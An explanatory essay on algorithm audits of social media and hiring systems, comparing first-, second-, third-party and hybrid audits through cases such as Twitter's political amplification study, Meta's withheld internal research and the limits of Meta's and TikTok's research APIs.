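# Hybrid First- and Second-Party Algorithm Audits: Platform Data Access, Auditor-Designed Studies and the Dispute over Impartiality

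## Who audits an algorithm, and who controls the audit

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of an automated system, such as a search engine, a social media feed or a hiring tool, for unfair or otherwise harmful behaviour. The auditor typically gives the system many inputs that differ in one respect and compares the outputs.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known audit that began in 2012, when the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name on Google to find one of her papers. She saw an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?", though she had no arrest record. A search for a colleague's name brought up an advertisement from the same company that did not mention arrest. Sweeney then collected the advertisements that Google showed for more than 2,000 real people's names, some more likely to belong to Black people and some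 to white people. The advertisements mentioned arrest up to 25% more often for Black-sounding names than for white-sounding ones.

The study could not determine the cause. The advertiser might have aimed the arrest wording at Black names, or Google's system might have picked that wording because people clicked on it more often. The companies, not outside researchers, held the records that might answer the question.

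A hybrid audit is meant to avoid this problem. Outsiders set at least part of the question or the analysis, and the firm supplies the data or runs the study. People who audit algorithms disagree about whether an auditor who depends on the firm this way can still judge it fairly.

Algorithm audits derive from the audit study rather than from accounting. Economists at the US housing department developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords, as Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) recount in *Auditing Algorithms*. Metaxa and colleagues stay close to that origin and treat an audit as external by design. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, point out that other writers mean something nearer to a compliance check. They define an audit broadly enough to cover both, as an empirical study that compares a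 system's performance with the behaviour people expect of it and forms part of holding someone accountable.

### First, second and third parties

The standard classification sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the firm. In a first-party audit, the firm's staff examine its own system. In a second-party audit, an outside auditor does the work under a contract with the firm. In a third-party audit, the outside auditor has no contract with the firm. A third-party audit conducted without the firm's consent is called an adversarial audit.

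*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, gives examples of first-, second- and third-party auditors. Twitter had an internal machine-learning ethics team. The consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing examines other companies' products for a fee. The news organisation ProPublica, which had no tie to the vendor, analysed a commercial score for predicting reoffending and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The survey's 152 respondents included 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors.

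Sources differ in how they label audits. Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* uses both "internal" and "second-party" for an audit that independent outsiders carry out with a system's developers. It also treats "third-party" and "adversarial" as synonyms, so it has no category for an outsider who has the firm's consent but no contract. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for yearly "independent audits". AlgorithmWatch's *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, a joint statement with the research group AI Forensics, classes these as second-party audits because the platform hires and pays the auditor.

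In a draft of its general auditing standard, ISO (2025), the international standards body, uses "second party" in yet another sense, to mean an organisation that audits its own suppliers. That auditor is the customer, so a lenient audit would leave it with a bad product. An auditor hired by the audited firm has closer to the opposite incentive.

Different sources may label the same audit differently. The hiring-software company pymetrics marketed an audit of its screening tool as "third-party". *Who Audits the Auditors?* lists it as second-party, and *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) lists it as internal. According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), the auditors called it "cooperative". Whichever label a company uses, readers still have to find out who paid for the audit and who could have stopped its publication.

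### What outsiders can do alone

Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs for auditing an internet platform, and later work still starts from their list.

- In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm itself. Firms guard their code as a trade secret, and reading it often settles little, because a ranking system's behaviour depends on the personal data that goes into it. Expert programmers disagreed in public about what the published part of Reddit's ranking code did.
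- In a noninvasive user audit, users report what they saw or share their search results. The platform notices nothing, but memory is unreliable, and without random assignment the researcher can rarely say what caused a difference.
- In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform repeated requests and saves the answers. This too lacks random assignment, and it may break the platform's terms of service.
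- In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users. The researcher controls exactly how the fake users differ, at the price of deceiving the platform and feeding it false data.
- In a crowdsourced audit, hired or volunteer humans take the place of the programs. The legal risk is lower and the cost higher. Sandvig and colleagues thought this design the most promising.

Researchers still rely mostly on the last four. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) notes that the vast majority of empirical audits infer an algorithm's behaviour from its outputs. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, describes bots and recruited participants as the main tools for doing this.

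### Why outsiders want the firm's help

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022) argue in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* that these outside methods are reaching hard limits, and they list confounding variables first. Suppose a job advertisement reaches more men than women. Men may have been favoured by the platform's relevance estimator, the model that scores how likely a user is to respond to a post or an advertisement. But rival advertisers may have bid more for women's attention, or women may have used the site less that week. An outside auditor sees only who received the advertisement, and so cannot tell which of these explanations is correct.

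Researchers took years to work around this difficulty. Sweeney published the first evidence of skewed delivery in 2013. In 2019, another team showed that Facebook's algorithm skewed the delivery of job and housing advertisements even when the advertiser had chosen a balanced audience. A 2021 study then ruled out differences in job qualifications, which US law accepts as a justification, as the explanation for the skew. A platform's help does not remove the difficulty. Twitter's own staff found that its feed amplified the political right more than the left, but they could not determine why because of confounding.

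Outsiders also need proxies. A platform may not report how many Black or white users saw an advertisement, so auditors have built audiences from public voter records and inferred the racial split from them. These proxies introduce measurement error and limit a study to the places and traits that the records cover. The people in the records also take part without knowing it.

Audits can also be expensive. One study of how Facebook delivered political ads cost up to $13,000, according to *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), and repeating an experiment to follow a trend means paying again. Sock puppets often need separate hardware and verified phone numbers. Browser extensions that let volunteers record what they see are cheaper, but they work on desktop computers, and Imana and colleagues report that 98.3% of Facebook users use the phone app.

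The legal threat to auditors has changed since Sandvig and colleagues wrote. In 2014 a lawyer advised one of them that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In March 2020 a federal court ruled that online discrimination studies do not violate that law, a decision Metaxa and colleagues cite. Platforms can still obstruct audits in other ways. Facebook has shut down accounts that New York University researchers used to study political advertising, changed its interfaces in ways that broke auditing tools, and threatened to sue researchers who scraped its pages.

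### Two kinds of hybrid audit

Sandvig and colleagues expected firms to resist audits, though they thought a company with nothing to hide might consent to one to build trust. Audits with the company's consent now exist, but there is no agreed name for them. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* defines a "cooperative audit" as one that the platform knows about and provides special access for, with rules to protect the auditor's independence. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) classifies audits as internal, cooperative or external instead of first-, second- or third-party.

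Imana and colleagues prefer the term "platform-supported auditing". They present their version as a new type of audit, beyond the five that Sandvig and colleagues describe, because the auditor would use an interface closed to ordinary users and advertisers but would never see the source code. It is better not to call this a "collaborative audit", because Sandvig and colleagues use that term for an audit with volunteers from the public.

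The arrangement takes two forms. One is the research API, a programmatic interface through which a platform lets approved outsiders query some of its data. Once the firm or a body appointed by law approves an application, the researcher can request, for instance, every public post that contains a certain word in a certain week. The firm decides in advance which kinds of record a query can reach. When Imana and colleagues examined Facebook's and YouTube's programmes, these offered only public posts, comments, videos and similar material. Researchers can use this material to study what people published, but they can learn little from it about how the ranking system treated it.

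In the other form, the auditor-designed study, outsiders write the questions and methods, and the firm collects the data or does the computation. The firm might pull records that no interface exposes, or change the feed for a random half of the participants. Random assignment is the surest way to separate the algorithm's effect from other influences. Outsiders can do a version of this alone, with a browser extension that reorders volunteers' feeds, but such extensions generally work only on desktop computers, while the firm can also change the feeds of phone users.

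Neither form fits well into a classification by contract. A university researcher who uses a platform's research API resembles a third party in taking no money from the platform. But the researcher has usually accepted terms of use, and the platform can withdraw access.

### Independence, impartiality and access

Much of the dispute over such auditors conflates independence, impartiality and access. Independence means having no ties, such as payment or revocable access, that give an auditor reason to favour the firm. Impartiality means judging the evidence without favour. Access is what the auditor is allowed to see and do.

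Independence protects impartiality but does not guarantee it. In older audit studies, researchers sent pairs of testers to apply in person for jobs or mortgages. The testers knew what the study was about, so critics alleged that researchers who expected discrimination might subtly produce it. Nobody had paid those researchers to favour a landlord or an employer, so any partiality would have been towards their own hypothesis. A paid auditor may still read the evidence fairly, but AlgorithmWatch fears a tendency it calls audit capture, in which auditors come to serve their clients' interests because they want to keep lucrative contracts.

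An auditor's level of access is separate from who conducts the audit and who controls it, and more access is not always worth having. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with varying access to a model's internals, numbers of queries and amounts of computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to internals for estimating how differently a model treated two groups. Access to internals was decisive, however, for catching a developer who had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another.

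The models in both tasks were small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not apply to a commercial feed. They still suggest that an auditor who wants to measure a disparity should probably ask for more queries first, and that one who suspects the firm of manipulating its answers needs to see inside the model. Firms are reluctant to allow that access.

### Six points of control

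Because the labels are unreliable, it helps to ask about six points of control: who chooses the audit's questions, who selects the accounts or posts in the sample, who runs the computation, who holds the raw data, who pays, and who decides on publication. The last includes pre-publication review, which is a firm's contractual right to read the findings before release, with or without the right to remove material.

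Suppose someone wants to know whether a social network's feed ranks job vacancies lower for women than for men. The table shows a typical arrangement for each type of audit, though real contracts differ.

| Point of control | First-party | Second-party | Third-party (adversarial) | Hybrid: research API | Hybrid: auditor-designed study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Firm's staff choose it | Firm and auditor agree it in the contract | Auditor chooses it | Auditor, if the available data can answer it | Auditor, with the firm's agreement |
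| Sample | Firm's user logs | Logs that the firm extracts | 200 test accounts, half "women", half "men" | Auditor selects from records the firm exposes | Auditor writes the rules, firm draws the users |
| Computation | Firm | Auditor, often on the firm's machines | Auditor | Firm answers queries, auditor analyses | Firm runs the auditor's plan |
| Raw data | Firm | Firm; auditor has temporary access | Auditor | Firm; auditor keeps an extract | Firm |
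| Payment | Firm | Firm pays a fee | Grant or newsroom | Grant; firm maintains the interface | Firm covers running costs, universities their own staff |
| Publication | Firm | Depends on the contract | Auditor | Auditor, under the API's terms | Auditor, after the firm's review |

The adversarial auditor controls all six points but may still have the weakest evidence about real people, because its 200 invented accounts have no friends and no history. The auditor-designed study covers actual users, but its weakness is the sample. Suppose the firm's engineers leave out everyone who has switched off personalised ranking, perhaps by honest mistake, and women who kept seeing poor job posts were the most likely to switch it off. The measured gap would shrink, and the auditor could not detect the omission from the results, even with control over the question and the final text.

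Counting how many of the six an auditor holds is of little use, because if the wrong party controls even one, it can undo the rest. Publication is the clearest example. The hiring-software firm HireVue paid for an outside audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* records that the company was then criticized for misrepresenting the results and for requiring a non-disclosure agreement to see the report. However careful the auditor had been, the public could not freely check the company's account against the report.

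## Audits that a firm runs on itself

A firm that audits its own system has access to its training data, unreleased models, design documents and engineers. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google employees, sets out a procedure for using that access. The procedure is called SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The firm does the audit before launch, when it can still change or cancel the product. Outside audits usually come after launch, when the system may already have harmed people.

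Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented consultancy that has two invented clients. One wants a tool that flags children at risk of abuse, and the other wants a smile detector that triggers a photo booth's camera.

### SMACTR stage by stage

In the scoping stage, the auditors read the product proposal and ask whom the system could harm, but they hardly examine the system itself. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, with help from independent experts and from groups the product might harm. For the screening tool, they would note that a poor model could contribute to a child's death or break up a family. Outsiders rarely see the proposal, so they cannot tell which risks the firm knew about when it went ahead.

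During **mapping**, the auditors identify who built each part of the system and interview them. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard aerospace method that lists the foreseeable ways a product could go wrong. The interviews matter because separate teams can each make sensible decisions that combine into a bad system. They also bring out value judgements. An outsider might measure how often the screening tool raises false alarms and misses real abuse, but would not learn who chose that balance or why.

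During **artifact collection**, the auditors check that the product team has written the expected documents, such as a datasheet on the training data and a model card on how well the model performs for different groups. If a document is missing, they can sometimes make the team write it. The smile detector's datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

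Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the recommendation code that X, formerly Twitter, has published and reached 13 dead ends, where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the company left out. They liken the resulting inventory to what the mapping and artifact collection stages would yield without access to engineers. An internal auditor could ask a colleague for the missing pieces.

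In the testing stage, the auditors feed the system inputs chosen to make it fail, such as family profiles that differ in race or income, and then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. Outsiders can come closer to matching this stage than any other. They can run similar tests through a public interface, but only on the finished product. They also have to guess where to look, while the internal team has its list of likely failures from the mapping stage.

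In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the firm's stated principles and draw up a repair plan with the engineers. They might have the smile detector retrained on more varied faces and recommend that the firm drop the screening tool. They file all the documents together, as makers of medical devices must, so that someone can later reconstruct the decisions. An outsider can make the same recommendations but usually cannot see whether the firm followed them.

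Raji and colleagues leave hard questions open, including which systems a firm should audit and how large a gap between groups is acceptable. They concede that internal auditors share the firm's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Because both clients are invented, the paper shows what internal access makes possible but offers no evidence that internal auditors find the problems in practice, or that managers listen when they do.

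### Twitter's audit of political amplification

Twitter's study of its own feed is one example. In 2016 the company began using machine learning to choose and order the posts in each user's home timeline. It kept a random 1% of accounts on the old feed, which showed the newest posts first, to measure the ranking's effects. Another random 4% of accounts, with the ranked feed, formed the comparison group. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used these groups to test whether the ranking favoured one political side.

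Twitter compared about 11.6 million accounts without a ranked feed to 46.5 million with one, according to The Conversation. Many of these accounts were dormant or bots, but nearly 2 million in the unranked group were active daily. No outsider could have made this comparison, because only Twitter could keep accounts off the ranked feed for four years.

The researchers collected the posts of 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries from April to August 2020. They counted a user as having seen a post if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For each day, let R be the number of people in the ranked group who saw at least one post from a party, and let U be the number in the unranked group. Then:

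amplification = ((R + 1) / (4U + 4) − 1) × 100%

The 4 corrects for the ranked group being four times as large as the unranked group, and the added constants prevent division by zero. If 1,000 people in the unranked group saw a party's posts, equal reach would mean about 4,000 people in the ranked group saw them. If 8,000 did, amplification is about 100%, or double the reach.

Ranking increased the reach of every major party, but not equally. Huszár and colleagues compared the largest mainstream party of the left with that of the right in each country. The right-wing party gained significantly more in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada. In Canada the Liberals gained 43% and the Conservatives 167%, and in the UK Labour gained 112% and the Conservatives 176%. Germany showed no significant difference. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained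 less than moderate ones.

The gap disappeared when the researchers compared individual politicians instead of whole parties. Both results can be true because the party figure counts each reader only once. If two politicians in the same party reach the same readers, their joint audience is hardly larger than either one's own. Two parties whose members gain equally can therefore differ in combined reach. The paper reports both measures, but its finding that the feed favours the right depends on measuring by party.

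### Why the study could not name a cause

Although users were assigned to the groups at random, Huszár and colleagues declined to give a formal estimate of the ranking's causal effect. People in the unranked group still saw posts that users of the ranked feed had reshared, so the ranking influenced both groups. The researchers expected this to make the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking, so the ranking kept changing during the experiment.

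Even with a clean estimate, the study could not have explained why the right gained more, because it compared the whole ranked feed with the old feed and never varied one part at a time. The ranked feed used several models to predict whether a user would like, reply to or share a post, applied hand-written rules, and included posts from accounts the user did not follow.

Huszár and colleagues suggested that parties might use Twitter differently. Researchers at New York University proposed another explanation in *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (The Washington Post, 2021). They had found that conservative politicians more often attract large numbers of critical replies. A model that promotes posts with many replies might count that mockery as interest. Imana and colleagues argue that auditors cannot settle such questions from counts of who saw a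 post, and need the relevance estimator's score for each post.

According to Engadget's *Twitter says its algorithms amplify the ‘political right’*, Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said that explaining the pattern was much harder than finding it and that her team would look into it.

### Why academic co-authors did not make it a hybrid

The paper appeared in the journal *PNAS*, and its authors' affiliations include Cambridge, University College London and Berkeley, but they did the work for Twitter. The company allotted staff time to the project and paid Moritz Hardt of Berkeley as a consultant. Hardt's contract adds an element of second-party auditing, but nobody independent of Twitter chose the question or the analysis. In Meta's study of the 2020 US election, by contrast, academics whom the company did not pay designed the experiments.

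Twitter could also block publication, because its policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams all had to approve the paper. Huszár and colleagues write that the reviewers asked for no changes and that they knew of no paper that Twitter had blocked. Earlier comments from colleagues seem to have improved the study. For instance, the policy team objected to covering only the US and the UK, so the researchers added every country for which they had enough data.

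Readers have to take most of this on trust. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses in advance but did not make the document public. They offered other researchers enough summary data to redraw the main charts, but not the logs they had used to count views. An outsider could therefore check the final calculations but not the counts behind them.

### Findings that stay inside the firm

Twitter published a result that was awkward for the company, and Platformer praised it in *How Twitter got research right*. Facebook's research on teenagers became public through a leak. In September 2021, Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) described slides from studies that the company had run over three years, in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic For Teen Girls, Its Research Shows*. In one, 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram added to their unhappiness at times when they already disliked their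 bodies.

A month before the leak, two US senators had asked the company for its research on young people's mental health. It sent a six-page letter without the studies and said it kept such work confidential "to promote frank and open dialogue". This argument has some merit, since the slides are blunt and employees who expect outside readers may well write more cautiously. But the company's public statements played down harms that its own researchers were describing to its executives.

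The leak is better evidence that Facebook withheld research than that its platforms caused harm. Most of the studies asked teenagers how they felt, and Facebook's researchers told Wells and colleagues that some had small samples and that cause and effect were unclear in some of the findings. Facebook denied that it systematically ignores inconvenient research. But some of the withheld work concerned the ranking algorithm. According to The Day's *Facebook keeps researching its own harms*, internal teams found that a 2018 change to the news feed, meant to encourage "meaningful interactions", had promoted outrageous and divisive political content.

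A later dispute shows why secrecy makes such evidence hard to judge. In a 2020 project code-named Mercury, Meta (then called Facebook) studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to company documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). School districts suing Meta allege that it shut the research down because of this result. Meta says the method was flawed, according to ThePrint's *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research*. Meta may be right, but it did not publish the study, so other scientists could not check.

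In August 2026, lawyers for 29 US states accused Meta in court of covering up research that showed Instagram to be addictive for teenagers (Kerr, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The settlement does not establish that the accusation was true.

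Outsiders thus see only a selection of a firm's internal audits and cannot tell how the firm chose them. Even Twitter's record of never blocking a paper does not show which questions its researchers decided not to ask.

### Audit teams that disappear

Twitter's ethics team did not last long enough to be relied on to explain what caused the gap. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and about a week later it fired all but one member of the team. Syme reports in *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers* that the last member quit that November. The team had expected the firings and rushed to publish several papers around the time of the sale, one of them through a service that did not require peer review first.

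Twitter's change of owner was unusual, but firms also cut such teams in the ordinary course of business. Taylor (2022) reports in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that Meta disbanded the team in September 2022, a year after a vice-president had praised the team's work.

More recently Meta has moved to automate its internal reviews. Human evaluators used to do almost all of its checks for privacy risks, harm to minors and the spread of misleading content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these checks, including reviews of important changes to its algorithms. Product teams fill in a questionnaire and an AI system assesses the risks from their answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data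 protection*. Meta says that it will automate only low-risk decisions, humans will still handle complex cases, and products in the EU will go through a separate process.

Automation could let a firm review many more changes than its staff could. But a review based on a questionnaire starts from what the product team already knows and chooses to write down. SMACTR's interviews are meant to find what the team has missed.

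The EU's Digital Services Act now requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, including risks from the design of their recommendation systems.

### What a hybrid adds and what it loses

The main benefit of a hybrid audit is that outsiders can ask questions the firm might not have asked. Outsiders working with Twitter could have investigated the cause of the gap, for instance by asking the company to stop rewarding replies in the feeds of a random group of users. If the right's advantage had shrunk, that would have supported the mockery explanation. But Twitter would have had to agree to the experiment, and the outsiders would still have depended on its logs.

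A hybrid audit can also make it harder for a firm to suppress a result, but only if the outside partners have the right to publish. Meta's scientists ran Project Mercury with Nielsen, an outside survey company, yet the findings became public only through a lawsuit.

A firm cannot dismiss a university researcher the way Twitter dismissed its ethics team, but it can cut off the data, leaving the researcher with only methods that need no permission. Outsiders have kept auditing Twitter's feed with such methods, using far smaller samples. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (2023) found that the feed boosted far-left friends' posts by 21.8% for far-left volunteers, but it had only 51 such volunteers, and the margin of error ran from 5% to 43%.

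Small outside studies can, however, measure things that a firm's logs do not record. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) had users rate the posts they were shown. Compared with a newest-first feed, Twitter's ranking showed them more partisan posts and more hostility towards the other political side, and left them feeling worse about that side. Twitter's internal audit had counted who saw a post but had not measured how it made them feel. A hybrid audit could combine such ratings with the firm's much larger sample.

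A hybrid audit loses most of what SMACTR's early stages provide. Its auditors usually arrive after launch, with an agreed set of data and little or no access to design documents or engineers. An internal auditor who notices something odd can pull new records and question the person responsible, while a hybrid auditor may have to negotiate for each extra table. Internal auditors can also recommend that the firm cancel a product before anyone has used it.

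## Research APIs and published code: what platforms hand over

With a research API, outsiders don't have to negotiate for each extra table, but they can get only the records the platform has chosen to include. EU law requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data, and most do so through a research API.

Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether Instagram and TikTok promoted one party's posts more than another's before an election. The official sources of data are the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts from Meta's platforms, and TikTok's Research API.

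### Getting approved

To get platform data, a researcher must first belong to an eligible organisation. Meta admits people at academic institutions and at non-profits whose main purpose is research. TikTok also asks applicants to say who funds the work, provide evidence of an ethical review and explain why the project needs the data, according to its *Research Tools*. A reporter at a commercial newspaper would not normally qualify for access to either platform's data.

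Applicants describe their project and the data it needs. The Secure Data Access Center (CASD), a French body that manages access to confidential data, reviews applications for Meta. Its review takes two to three weeks, and Meta's own processing can take another two to three weeks. TikTok reviews applications itself and usually replies within four weeks.

Some applicants wait much longer. The Slovak research institute KInIT applied for access to TikTok's API and, after rejections and appeals, received access only to a more restricted service, as it recounts in *Exploring TikTok’s Virtual Compute Environment (VCE)*. Delays like this can end a project before it starts. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win a grant and need a grant to get through the process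 of obtaining data.

The researcher then accepts Meta's terms. Under the December 2025 version, Meta can end the agreement at any time "for any or no reason" and does not guarantee that the data are accurate or complete. If Meta ends the agreement, the researcher can keep the charts and tables already produced but must delete the data behind them. The terms also forbid using the data "for benchmarking purposes". Meta does not define the phrase, and a cautious university lawyer might read it as covering tests of the library itself.

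### Querying the data

Once approved, the political scientist can request, for example, every public post from the candidates' accounts in the month before the vote. Both platforms limit how much one researcher can retrieve. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* that Meta caps comment retrieval at 500,000 a week. The most-commented post in their sample had about 3.2 million comments, which would take more than six weeks to collect. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers* reports that in 2024, requests for older TikTok videos often ended in a server error and still counted against the daily quota.

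Each record contains the post's text, date and some counts, but much less information than the platform sends to an ordinary user's browser. For one Instagram post, Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 pieces of information in the browser's data, 100 in Meta's API and 14 in the library's web page. The missing fields seem to include fact-checking labels, content warnings and signs that Instagram had reduced a post's distribution. The platforms do not document these fields, so the researchers had to infer what they mean from the field names.

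The counts can also be out of date. Meta's view counts can be up to 17 days old, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. TikTok takes up to 48 hours to add a new video to its API and up to ten days to update the video's statistics, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A video that a moderator removes within its first day may never appear in the API.

### Analysis, deletion and publication

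Users of Meta's API work inside a secure online environment. They can import their own code and machine-learning models but not data, and they can export results but not posts. TikTok lets academics retrieve individual records, but non-profits outside academia must use its Virtual Compute Environment, the service KInIT received access to.

TikTok's *Getting Started* describes two stages for working in that environment. The researcher first writes an analysis script and tests it on a random sample of records. TikTok then runs the script on all its public data and checks that the output contains only aggregated results, such as averages or regression coefficients. TikTok says it checks only for information about individuals. KInIT found that the test sample included only creators with at least 25,000 followers, so a script might first run on smaller accounts in the second stage, where the researcher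 cannot see individual records.

Both companies also make researchers discard data. Meta's environment erases researchers' files on the first of each month. TikTok's API users must refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever has disappeared from the API. TikTok's earlier terms set the interval at 15 days, according to UCSB DREAM Lab's *The TikTok API*. These deletions protect people who have taken down their own posts, but they destroy researchers' copies of posts that moderators removed. Another team that repeats the analysis a few months later will work with different data.

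Meta does not ask to read manuscripts that use only data from its library, but it wants to be told when they are published. TikTok's earlier terms required researchers to send it a copy 30 days before publication, as a courtesy.

YouTube and X have not built a comparable research library. YouTube's researcher programme gives university researchers a larger quota on its developer API. Tech Policy Press' *TikTok's API Guidelines Are a Minefield for Researchers* criticises YouTube's 30-day refresh rule, which prevents researchers from keeping data as long as research norms require. X sells access by volume and has a separate application route for researchers who study risks in the EU.

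| Interface | Main users | Limit on volume | What the researcher can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Content Library API | Academics and research non-profits | 500,000 records in any seven days | Results, but not the posts |
| TikTok Research API | Academics in the US, Canada, the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area | 1,000 requests and 100,000 records a day | Records, refreshed at least every 30 days |
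| TikTok Virtual Compute Environment | Non-profits, mainly in the EU | 5,000 sample records a day for testing | Aggregated results |
| YouTube researcher programme | University researchers | Depends on the project | Records, refreshed every 30 days |
| X API | Paying customers | Depends on the price | Posts that users have not since deleted |

### Why public posts say little about ranking

The political scientist can now see what each party published and roughly how widely each post spread. None of these interfaces provides the other information needed to audit ranking: who saw each post, where it appeared in their feeds, which posts the system passed over, and how it scored them all.

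The view count is the closest substitute. Meta counts a view each time a post is fully visible on someone's screen for at least a quarter of a second. Repeat views count, so 10,000 views could mean that 10,000 people saw a post once or that 1,000 people saw it ten times. Views of reshared copies also count towards the original post. If one party's posts get twice as many views per follower as another's, the algorithm may have promoted them, or the party's supporters may have shared them more. To tell these apart, researchers would need a group of users without a ranked feed, as in Twitter's internal audit, and no research API offers one.

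Some researchers record what bots or volunteers see and then look up those posts in a platform's research API. This works on TikTok, where a video's web address contains an identifier that the API accepts. Meta's Content Library uses different identifiers and cannot look up a post by its address, so Bekavac and Mayer had to match Instagram posts through automated searches and check the doubtful cases by hand.

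Keyword searches can miss posts that the algorithm favours. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *TikTok just announced the data it’s willing to share. What’s missing?* describes election rumours that keyword searches often failed to find, even though TikTok promoted them on its For You page, the main recommended feed.

Research APIs are better suited to studying what people publish. Bai and Gu (2026), in *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias*, collected the videos of 14 British and American comedians through TikTok's API, manually and through a commercial service. The API returned more videos than either of the other methods and supplied eight kinds of information that they lacked. But it provided transcripts for only about a tenth of the videos, more of them from American men.

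### Errors in the data

Even for questions that public data can answer, researchers have to trust that the data are complete. Facebook supplied an incomplete data set through Social Science One, a programme that two American professors founded in 2018 to give academics access to the company's data. The data set counted how users had viewed and shared tens of millions of links. In September 2021, Facebook admitted that it had left out about half of its US users, The New York Times reported.

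The omission skewed the data toward politically engaged users, because Facebook had included mainly people whose political leanings it could detect from their activity. A study using the data to estimate how much misinformation the average American saw could have been badly wrong. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the problem by comparing the data set with a report on popular posts that Facebook had published the month before. Without that report, the mistake might have lasted much longer. Facebook blamed a technical error.

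TikTok's API is easier to test, because anyone can compare its data with what the app or website displays. In *Beyond the margin of error* (Pearson, Silver and colleagues, 2025), two teams did this separately, one with videos about tobacco and the other with videos about elections. In data from before July 2024, the API often gave view counts several orders of magnitude too low. Counts of likes, shares and comments were also wrong, and some public videos were missing.

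Bai and Gu also found that, in data they retrieved in April 2024, the API's view counts were too low but its comment and share counts were higher than those collected by hand. No single correction factor would have fixed all the figures.

TikTok seems to have fixed the worst errors in its view counts later in 2024, but videos were still missing from its research API. The non-profit AI Forensics took about 260,000 videos from viewing histories that TikTok users had donated to research. The API returned neither data nor an explanation for 70,239 of them. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) describe in *TikTok's Research API* how the team scraped the videos' public pages to find out why.

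About 36% of the missing videos were no longer public, so the API had correctly withheld them. The team recovered another 18% by repeating its requests. It had requested videos in batches of 100, and the API sometimes dropped public videos from a batch that included a deleted one. The remaining 46%, about one in eight of all the donated videos, were public but still unavailable through the API.

TikTok's documentation explained some of these gaps, stating that the API excluded videos from Canada and from creators under 18. Other gaps had no known explanation. Nearly 10,000 of the missing videos were advertisements. The API also omitted videos that TikTok itself had posted, including one with more than 30 million views in which its chief executive responded to a US bill to ban the app.

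Entrena-Serrano and colleagues then ran a second test that did not depend on donated data. They asked the API for ten older videos from each creator whose videos TikTok had recommended to logged-out visitors in Germany during one week in May 2025. The API returned all ten for 69.3% of the 339 creators and none for 1.5%, including the British newspaper The Sun, with 30 million followers.

### How much of a feed the APIs cover

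Bekavac and Mayer tested how many of the posts recommended to a user can be retrieved through the platforms' research APIs. They ran one automated account on Instagram before the 2024 US presidential election and another on TikTok before the 2025 German election, and recorded more than 4,000 recommended posts. Through the APIs, they could retrieve about 50% of the Instagram posts and about 75% of the TikTok posts.

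The Instagram figure is out of date because it reflects Meta's earlier rule, which gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The current rule would exclude only about 2.5% of the same posts. This is a large improvement, but it also shows how much researchers' findings can depend on a threshold Meta sets.

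TikTok's shortfall probably has more to do with deletion. By early March 2025, about 23% of the recorded TikTok videos had gone offline, close to the share that the API could not supply. Only 54% of the political videos were still online, compared with 79% of the others, and at least a third of the videos that had gone offline had already reached 100,000 plays. A researcher who uses the API after an election therefore studies the videos that are still online, and may underestimate how much rule-breaking material voters saw. Data from two accounts with mainly political feeds cannot show how large this effect is for TikTok users in general.

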